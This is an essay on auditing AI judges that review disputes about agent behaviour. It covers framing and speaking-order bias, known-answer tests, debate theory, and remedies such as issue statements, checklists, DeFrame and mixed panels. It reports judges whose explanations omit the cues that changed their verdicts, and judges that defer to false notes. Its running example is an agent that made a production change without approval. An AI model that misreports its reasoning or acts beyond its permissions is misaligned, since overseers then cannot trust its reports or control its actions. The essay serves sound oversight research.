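Two runs of each version are enough to estimate these averages, but too few to tell which of the 46 disputes really depend on the question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests how many runs that takes. Two OpenAI judges compared the same pairs of answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. For the 15 least stable tasks, a majority vote needed 15 runs to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time. Running each of the 46 disputes 15 times under each question would take another 1,380 calls.

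The 13.6% average flip rate in that study isn't comparable with the 8% here, because the study counts runs that depart from the majority verdict. A judge with that rate can disagree with itself on up to about 23% of pairs of runs, which would equal the entire flip rate in the example. The study also randomised the order of the two answers between runs, so position bias may have caused some of its flips. Setting the randomness to zero reduced the rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other, so the company would still need to measure its noise at that setting.

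### Cases with a known answer

A flip shows that the verdict depends on the question, but it doesn't show which of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge that gives the same wrong verdict every time would get a perfect score on *JudgeSense*, which deliberately measures only consistency. To count errors, the company needs disputes in which the written policy names the issue and the facts on that issue are clear. Two people who know the policy should agree on the right verdict in each dispute without reading the debate.

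Suppose 80 of the 200 disputes meet this standard. Side A should win 40 of them and side B the other 40. When side A opens, it actually wins these numbers of disputes.

| | A's wins under A's question | A's wins under B's question |
|---|---|---|
| **A should win (40 disputes)** | 38 | 34 |
| **B should win (40 disputes)** | 8 | 3 |

The judge decides 70 of the 80 disputes correctly under A's question and 71 under B's, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the effect of the framing. But the errors affect different people. The judge wrongly condemns eight agents and wrongly clears two under A's question, while it wrongly condemns three and wrongly clears six under B's.

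The table also shows that A's question makes the judge readier to find for A, whether or not A deserves to win, but no worse at telling good cases from bad ones. A standard measure of that ability, *d′*, converts A's win rates when it deserves to win and when it doesn't into positions on a bell curve and takes the distance between them. It is about 2.5 under both questions, so the question changes only the judge's threshold, which is how much it takes to convince the judge to find for A.

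*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) makes the same separation for 14 judges that assessed answers with and without a supporting explanation. A plausible explanation lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 points. Judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had first called "definitely incorrect" once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added text didn't support the answer.

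Known answers also let researchers see when outside information helps. Brown and colleagues counted how many verdicts their expert note changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. When the note was false, it overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the false note overturned an average of 18% of correct verdicts, but a note supporting the correct verdict fixed 30% of its wrong ones. About a third of those corrections came from better investigation.

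They used the majority verdict from three runs with the note and from three without it. That reduces noise but doesn't measure it, and a second set of three runs without the note would also have overturned some correct verdicts. The company's audit measures this noise by repeating the neutral version. For each known-answer dispute that the judge gets right under the neutral statement, the company can compare how often the judge errs when given A's or B's question with how often it errs when the neutral statement is rerun.

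The 80 disputes are probably easier than the rest, since two people could agree on them without a debate. The error rate measured on them is therefore likely too low for disputes where the policy is vague. The audit can still detect whether verdicts in those disputes depend on the question, but nobody can say how many of the verdicts are wrong.

### What the last speaker's advantage reveals

Speaking order can provide a warning even when nobody knows the right answer. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) prove a result about this for a simplified debate, where the world consists of many separate facts and the question has a true answer between 0 and 1. Both debaters know everything. Each commits to an answer, then they take turns revealing a fixed number of facts. The starting debater is chosen at random.

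Their judge is close to ideal. It starts with accurate probabilities for every possible world and updates them correctly, but it doesn't consider that a debater may have picked facts to mislead it. The debaters don't lie, because the judge could check a claim and punish the liar. Each debater's payoff is its opponent's distance from the judge's final belief minus its own distance from that belief.

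Suppose both debaters play as well as possible. Let *H* be the judge's final belief when the debater who wants a high number argues second, and *L* the final belief when the debater who wants a low number argues second. Arguing second never hurts in this model, so the gap *δ* = *H* − *L* is never negative. Kovařík and Carey show that every answer between *L* and *H* is equally good for a debater to give, and that whoever argues second gains the distance between the two debaters' answers, which can be as much as *δ*.

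If the ends of that range, *L* and *H*, are *δ* apart, at least one of them is *δ/2* or more from the truth. Since a debater may reasonably give either answer, the debate's worst error under optimal play is at least *δ/2*. It equals *δ/2* only when the truth is midway between *L* and *H*.

Suppose a judge must decide whether exactly one of two switches is up. The judge thinks each switch has a 10% chance of being up, so it initially puts the chance that exactly one is up at 18%. Both are actually up, so the right answer is no. Each debater may reveal one fact, either the position of a switch or something irrelevant.

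If the "yes" side argues second, it reveals that one switch is up, unless its opponent already has. The judge then expects the other switch to be down and ends at 90%. If the "no" side argues second, the "yes" side can't safely reveal a switch, because its opponent would reveal the other one. Both debaters reveal something irrelevant, and the judge stays at 18%. The two verdicts are 72 points apart, so the error can be at least 36 points. It reaches 90 points when the "yes" side argues second, because the truth is 0%, which lies outside the range between the verdicts. If each debater could reveal two facts, either could show both switches. The judge would then reach the truth in both orders, and arguing second would no longer be an advantage.

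A verdict that changes with speaking order is a warning sign, but a verdict can also be wrong without changing. Suppose a claim is true only if four unlikely conditions all hold. All four do, but each side may reveal just three facts. The honest debater can't show all four, and its opponent won't reveal the missing one. The judge therefore stays close to "no" whoever argues second, even though the claim is true.

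The model also leaves out frames, since its question never changes and its judge responds only to facts. Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring and framing might favour the first speaker in real debates. That happened in the worked example, where a side's win rate was 10 points higher when it opened. The company can't convert this difference into an error by halving it.

A similar bound holds for ordinary verdicts, without an ideal judge or optimal debaters. If a dispute has one right answer and the judge gives opposite verdicts in two versions of it, one of those verdicts must be wrong. The error rate across both versions is therefore at least half the flip rate. If every dispute had one right answer, the 46 flips between A's question and B's with A opening would mean at least 46 wrong verdicts out of 400, or 11.5%. The count would have to exclude disputes in which the policy allows either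 frame.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

Several studies from 2026 suggest that reading the judge's explanations for signs of a borrowed frame would miss a lot, though it would be much cheaper than the audit, which takes thousands of calls. These studies measured how often explanations omit the influence of labels, personal details and warnings about consequences. They didn't test issue statements, so they don't show how often explanations omit a frame.

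Marioriyad and colleagues asked six older AI models to choose the better of two answers or stories and give a short reason. When one story was labelled as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted 71 points towards the newer label, but it never mentioned the date in its reasons. Labels giving the writer's age also shifted all six models' verdicts on stories, and none mentioned the labels.

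There were exceptions on factual answers, where Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On stories, Gemma never mentioned it and Qwen did so 5% of the time. An auditor therefore can't assume that a judge that discloses an influence on one task will disclose it on another. Brief reasons leave things out, so failing to mention the date doesn't show that a judge was hiding it.

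In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three judges assessed 1,520 responses for safety, sometimes with a sentence in the prompt about what their scores would lead to. The researchers could also read the reasoning of one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt said that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users, the share of borderline responses that this judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. That was the largest drop in the main safety tests, and most were much smaller.

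The researchers searched 4,560 reasoning traces for keywords and found no reference to the consequences, though the search could have missed paraphrases. The zero is also a little suspicious because the keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of dangerous requests. The search may not have worked as intended, and the finding would be stronger if people had read a sample of the traces. The researchers also didn't rerun identical prompts, which matters because they ran the judge with some randomness.

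Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a more careful method in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect, and used McNemar's test to find which differences changed decisions. They then examined the models' explanations only where the decision flipped, since the other cases give no evidence of influence. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped.

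In one such pair, both explanations used the same debt-to-income ratio, but it was an insurmountable concern in one and outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A judge of the production change could likewise treat the missing approval as decisive under one question and as a technicality under the other.

Explanations can still expose some failures. Brown and colleagues had a panel of models compare each wrongly overturned verdict with the same judge's work on the case without the expert note. In 67% and 75% of these failures for the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then deferred to the note. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent. An auditor could catch this by checking whether the verdict follows from the findings, but that check would miss a judge whose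 findings had shifted along with its verdict.

### Coding reasons for whose issue they repeat

Explanations are more useful after the crossed audit has shown where the verdict changes. The company can then record which side's issue each explanation treats as decisive, and check whether the decisive issue changes when the statement changes.

The coders should not know which statement the judge received. They read the explanation alongside A's and B's statements, shown in random order, and mark whether, according to the explanation, the verdict is based on A's issue, B's, both or neither. They should code the argument rather than phrases shared with either statement, and a mention of an issue should not be enough to count. For example, in "the agent had no approval, but this review concerns harm to customers", the verdict is based on B's issue, although A's is mentioned.

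Arcuschin and colleagues used a similar rule. Repeating a detail from the application didn't count as citing it, but discussing whether it should matter did, even if the model dismissed it. Their two human coders reached a kappa of 0.74 on 100 samples (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The model that coded the full set reached 0.67 against the humans and tended to mark citations that they didn't. A company could also use a model this way, after two people have coded a hundred explanations to check it against.

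*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) distinguishes cues that change a judge's decision from cues that change only its explanation. In the worked example, the coding might divide the 200 disputes that A opens into the following groups.

| | Explanation keeps the same issue | Explanation switches issue |
|---|---|---|
| **Same verdict under both questions** | 104 | 50 |
| **Verdict flips** | 16 | 30 |

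The 30 disputes in the bottom right are the most likely cases of a verdict following the frame. The 16 flips beside them may be noise, since identical reruns would produce about as many. Alternatively, the question may have influenced the judge without changing the issue it wrote about. In the 50 disputes above, the judge adopted whichever account it was given but reached the same verdict. Those verdicts could flip if the evidence were slightly more evenly balanced.

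The company should also code the identical reruns, because explanations vary by chance. If the issue switches in 40% of disputes when the statement changes and in 5% when nothing changes, the statement is clearly shaping the explanations.

A judge can be justified in adopting one side's issue, so the coders should also record whether the explanation cites the policy for that choice and whether the cited passage supports it. The most serious cases are known-answer disputes in which the policy makes outcomes decisive, but a judge given A's statement explains the verdict in terms of permissions and doesn't mention the policy.

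## Reducing dependence on the first frame

When an audit shows that verdicts depend on the first frame, the easiest response is to warn the judge, but warnings have worked poorly. Telling a model judge to disregard earlier scores didn't remove their effect, and people who spotted a debater's biased tactics were no better at finding the culprit. The remedies below give the judge a specific task or change what it sees. Researchers have tested most of them on numbers, wording or factual questions, and hardly any on competing frames.

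### Arguing against the first answer

*Considering the opposite* means listing reasons why a first answer may be wrong before giving a final one. It addresses the influence of both the opener's speech and the judge's own written reasons, because the judge does it after taking in an account of the case but before reaching a verdict.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether thinking of arguments against a suggested figure reduces its influence. An experimenter brought a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent to 60 car mechanics and dealers and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told half of them that he thought the car should sell for about 5,000 German marks, and told the other half 2,800. He then asked whether his figure was too high or too low, and what they thought the car was worth. Before asking these two questions, he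 told half of each group that a friend thought the figure was wrong, and asked them what argued against it.

| Figure the expert heard | Average estimate without listing reasons | Average estimate after listing reasons against the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| **Gap** | **1,043** | **347** |

Listing reasons against the figure cut the gap between estimates by two thirds, to 347 marks. With only 15 experts in each group, the remaining gap could be chance. Some experts may also have changed their estimates because the friend disagreed with the figure, regardless of the reasons they listed themselves. Experts who listed more reasons against the 5,000 marks tended to give lower estimates, but there was no such link between reasons and estimates for the 2,800 marks.

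In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events after seeing a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random. Some first listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and some listed none. Listing arguments moved the estimates in the direction argued, but it didn't significantly shrink the gap between estimates made after seeing 20% and those made after seeing 80%.

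Arguing against the first frame can also overcorrect for it. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event gave estimates about 0.4 standard deviations lower than those who saw 20% and argued for it, although each group had only ten students. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make an accurate judgment worse.

A judge who is inclined to decide the production change case on permissions could write down the best reason to decide it on outcomes instead, such as the user's instruction to stop the timeouts. The judge should then check both issues against the review policy, since the first frame may be the right one.

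The evidence on models concerns anchors, and it conflicts on whether reasoning helps. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that reasoning reduced anchoring more than the other remedies it tried, though none removed it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that more deliberation didn't reduce it. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering lowered anchoring on all five test items, but anchoring increased in DeepSeek-V3 and the overall effect wasn't significant. A company could try the same with a frame, by having the judge write "the accusing side wants this case decided on permissions" before it considers whether to agree. This adds only one sentence to the judge's answer. A longer reasoning budget is not a dependable substitute for testing the judge.

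### A checklist, and who writes it

A checklist also addresses the opener's speech and the judge's reasons by requiring the judge to answer a fixed set of questions, including some that the opener's frame makes seem irrelevant. Courts have long used such lists. American judges, for example, weigh four factors when they decide whether a delay has violated a defendant's right to a speedy trial, and some appeals courts require trial judges to discuss every factor on a list.

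The evidence that lists protect judges is indirect. Researchers gave American judges two problems in which knowing the outcome might distort their judgment. In the first, the judges learned the result of an appeal and then said which result had been most likely. Among those told that the appeal court had upheld the ruling, 81.5% said this had been the most likely result, compared with 40.4% and 27.8% in the two groups told of other results.

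In the second problem, the judges decided whether the police had sufficient grounds to search the trunk of a car. Of the judges who knew that the search had uncovered drugs and a gun used in a murder, 27.7% found sufficient grounds, compared with 23.9% of those who didn't know what was in the trunk. That difference is small enough to be chance. The detailed rules on searches may have kept the outcome from swaying the judges, but the problems also differed in that the first asked for a prediction and the second for a ruling. The production change carries a similar risk, because a judge who knows that nothing broke may find it easier to excuse the missing approval.

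An online reminder system for doctors treating children reduced unsafe diagnostic workups from 45.2% to 32.7%. The reminders covered things doctors had overlooked. A judge influenced by the first argument's framing may see every fact and still dismiss many of them, and a reminder might not change that. Judges in trademark cases have often relied on just a few of the factors they were supposed to weigh.

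If four of a checklist's five items concern permissions, the company has stopped the side that argues first from framing the dispute, but has let the checklist's author frame every case instead. Each item should therefore cite the policy passage that makes it relevant.

### Comparing two framings before answering

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, built a remedy for slanted questions, which addresses the question's author. It takes four model calls.

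1. The model answers the question as written.
2. It works out whether the wording is positive or negative, and rewrites the question the other way round.
3. It reads both versions and writes a short guideline for answering them fairly and consistently.
4. It revises its first answer using the guideline.

Researchers tested DeFrame on eight open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. One test used BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. In a typical item, a man and a woman stay behind after a party, and the question is either who was acting irrationally or who was acting calmly. The right answer to both is that the story doesn't give enough information. The *framing disparity* is the model's bias score under the positive wording minus its score under the negative wording. On average, DeFrame reduced the size of this disparity by 92% and overall bias by 93%.

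Those gains are much larger than any others in this section, but Lim and colleagues used only the BBQ items that lack the information needed to answer. A model that always replied "not enough information" would have no bias and no framing disparity on these items, so the result can't show whether DeFrame preserves correct answers when the evidence favours one side. A judge of agent behaviour could become just as consistent by answering "unresolved" every time.

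They also added the steps one at a time. The table gives the size of the framing disparity for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column comes from a separate test of how often models gave harmful replies to questions built on stereotypes.

| Version | Disability | Gender | Race | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Model revises its answer | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
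| Model also writes a guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Model also compares both wordings | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

For this model, comparing the wordings made a clear difference only on the disability questions. Much of the improvement elsewhere came from having the model review its answer. The disparity in harmful replies fell by less than half.

DeFrame would need two changes before a company could use it on competing frames. First, it would have to rewrite the question as the other side would ask it, changing "did the agent exceed its permissions?" to "did it do what the user wanted without harm?" These questions can have different correct answers, so the model shouldn't try to make its answers agree. Second, the guideline should come from the review policy. If the model writes its own, it will choose which issue to judge in an intermediate step that neither side can contest.

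### Openings, objections and issue statements

Changes to the protocol act before the judge has formed a view.

With **blind simultaneous openings**, neither side sees the other's first speech before giving its own, so neither can take its frame from the other. Carro and colleagues used them in their 2026 debates but ran no sequential version for comparison. The method fails if both sides choose the same frame anyway, which could easily happen in that study because both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5.

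**A right to contest the question** addresses framing by the question's author and gives the respondent an alternative to accepting the opener's terms. It can work like the single, sourced objection to the judge's draft issue statement, with the judge ruling on the challenge before anyone argues about the answer. *Writeup* describes a distant precedent, cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explored at OpenAI in 2019.

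An objection adds a turn to the debate, and the extra turn may itself help a weak judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their model judge and let the first debater reply to its critic, the weakened judge became nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without that reply. But the debaters were arguing about answers to mathematics problems, so this doesn't show that contesting a question helps.

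Some judges may note the objection but judge as before. When Elasky and colleagues switched from consultancy to debate, one Qwen judge began to check different things, and the share of its errors that involved shortcuts fell by 26 percentage points. Another judge, gpt-oss, kept 92% of its verdicts and treated the critic as another source to defer to. A respondent with a weak case may also contest every question, since it loses nothing by objecting. The limit of one sourced objection makes this easier to handle.

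**An issue statement written before any argument** can limit how much the question's author and the first speaker influence the framing. A third party, such as the person responsible for the policy, could write it instead of the judge, so the judge would have no draft of its own to defend when objections arrive. Some courts similarly assign settlement talks and the trial to different judges, so that an extravagant demand made in the talks can't anchor the award.

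The weakness is that every later step relies on the statement. Someone who writes hundreds of statements may start naming permissions out of habit. The company should track how often each issue comes up and have a second person independently draft a sample of the statements.

There seems to be no direct test of whether any of these three changes reduces framing capture. An experiment could take 200 past disputes, including some with known answers, and run each under all eight combinations of the following choices:

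- sequential or blind openings
- with or without a right to contest the question
- with or without an issue statement written in advance

Each combination would need two debates per dispute, with each side speaking first once. Because the changes are meant to limit the influence of debaters' arguments for their own frames, the debaters would have to be free to make those arguments, which the audit forbids. The researchers would count how often the verdict changed with the speaking order, subtract how often it changed when debates were repeated in the same order, and check for errors in the disputes with known answers.

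If one change stops the verdict from depending on the order in 30 disputes but introduces that dependence in 10 others, the net improvement is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. An improvement of 5 points could go undetected. The full design needs 3,200 debates before the repeats, so a first study might compare only the company's current protocol and a version with all three changes.

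### Why a panel can share a mistake

A company might hope that several judges will correct one another. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, 507 people and a range of models judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Most read debates about the claims, and chose between a true statement and a false one before and after reading. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

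| Judges | Correct before the debate | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People, judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% |

(A weighted vote gives more say to judges who report more confidence.)

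The three gains for people were statistically significant, and the two for models were not. No panel method significantly raised the overall accuracy of model judges, and going from three judges to seven didn't help.

The 20-point gain from weighted voting comes mostly from the debate. The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people's individual answers, and those people were already right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. Voting therefore added about one point, and weighting the votes added about three more. The published percentages are consistent with 72 groups, in which case weighting would have raised the number of correct groups by only two. Discussion among the human judges didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

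Weighting judges' answers by confidence could backfire when the error comes from a frame. More confident people were more often right about these factual statements, but a judge who is deciding the wrong issue may still be completely confident.

The model panels more closely resemble the problem of a shared frame, because the researchers instructed each judge to start from a true or false belief about the topic. When most of a panel shared the false belief, a majority vote preserved the error. In discussions among three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, 25.1% of those in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Judges in the minority changed their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

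Mixed panels did better. Seven judges drawn from five models were 61.3% accurate before the debate, 58.3% after it, and 64.3% after they talked to each other, a net gain of only three percentage points. The judges also had different personas, so the gain can't be credited to the mix of models alone.

Other work finds that discussion can make judges less stable. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, measured how often a judge kept its verdict when they changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers. DeepSeek-V3 kept its verdict 82.1% of the time alone and 71.5% after one round with a critic. Every pairing of judge and critic became less consistent, and further rounds didn't restore the lost consistency. Some of the drop may be noise, because the measure doesn't subtract ordinary variation between runs. The prompts also encouraged the critic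 to disagree with the judge, which could change verdicts by itself.

They also tested a *meta-judge*, which reads independent verdicts from several models and then picks one or writes its own. It was about as consistent as a single judge, but the results differed by type of bias. With the full pool of four models, consistency improved in 9 of 12 comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and fell in 9 of 12 when they told every model that most people preferred a particular answer. The changes were mostly small. A plausible reason for the contrast is that models favour different positions, so their errors partly cancel, while a statement about what most people prefer pushes them all toward the same answer. A frame in the prompt would presumably act like that statement.

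The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a judge's severity score is *m + f + e*, where *m* is the score the case deserves, *f* is the effect of the frame and *e* is the judge's own random error. The average of *K* judges who read the same frame is:

*m + f + (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K)/K*

Adding judges shrinks the last term but doesn't change *f*. If the accusing side's frame adds two points to every score, a panel of seven will still score about two points too high, and the judges' close agreement will make the result look reliable.

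Voting can give worse results than averaging. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, discussed in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022), a majority of independent judges becomes more accurate as the panel grows if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If a misleading frame leaves each judge with a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time on a panel of three and 29% on a panel of seven.

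Judges also make some of the same mistakes without a shared frame. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of a panel's error as:

*ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K*

Here *ε* is each judge's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.16 for one judge and 0.09 for seven, and adding more judges can't bring it below 0.08. In the paper's tests of small models, the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time with a third as many calls.

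A panel is more useful if each judge sees a different order or wording. The framing then pushes the judges in different directions, and their disagreement shows that it matters. Averaging their verdicts would hide that disagreement and wouldn't reliably cancel the effect. In the audit's worked example, side A won 57% of disputes under the neutral statement, 70% under its own question and 55% under B's. The last two average 62.5%, which is still 5.5 points above A's neutral result. When the verdicts split, someone should go back to the policy.

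A critic without the judge's bias may also help. When Ma and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers, the judge's consistency after three rounds was 83.1%, compared with 64.8% when the critic was an ordinary copy of the judge. The equivalent for framing would be to have the critic read the evidence and the policy but neither side's speeches, though nobody seems to have tried this.

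### A complete protocol for the production change

The company can combine these remedies with the earlier precautions.

1. The file leaves out earlier scores and critiques, and the judge uses the redrafted review form.
2. The judge drafts the issue statement, considers one objection from each side and writes the final version.
3. The two sides hold a three-round simultaneous debate.
4. In a separate call, the judge answers the opposite of the form's question about approval.
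5. Four more calls each complete the form and give a verdict. Each gets a different combination of speaking order and order of the possible verdicts. Before deciding, the judge writes the best reason for using the other side's issue and checks it against the policy.
6. If all four verdicts agree and the two answers about approval are consistent, the verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides.

If the defending side objects to the judge's draft and the policy doesn't cover the issue, all four verdicts will share any mistake in the judge's choice. The company should therefore get four more verdicts using the rejected statement. If these differ from the first four, a person has to choose the issue and record why.

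| Step | Judge calls | Debater calls |
|---|---|---|
| Issue statement and objections | 2 | 2 |
| Three rounds of debate | 0 | 6 |
| Opposite question about approval | 1 | 0 |
| Verdicts | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7** | **8** |
| *The same debate with a single verdict* | *1* | *6* |

The protocol adds six judge calls and two debater calls per case. For a thousand cases, that is 6,000 extra judge calls, plus 800 if a fifth of them need verdicts under both statements.

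People's time may cost more than the calls. If the judge gives a different verdict on 8% of identical reruns, as in the audit's example, noise alone would split the four verdicts in about 15% of cases, and all of those would go to a person. When the split is three to one, the company could rerun the call that produced the odd verdict and accept the majority verdict if the rerun matches it. This would send fewer cases to a person, but it would miss some in which the order really mattered.

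If a case is serious enough to need several people, they should record their verdicts before they talk.

A company that can't afford the whole protocol should start with the issue statement, because it takes two judge calls and extra verdicts can't make up for asking the wrong question. The company can then add the other steps one at a time on old cases, run the audit before and after each, and drop any step that doesn't make its verdicts depend less on the frame.
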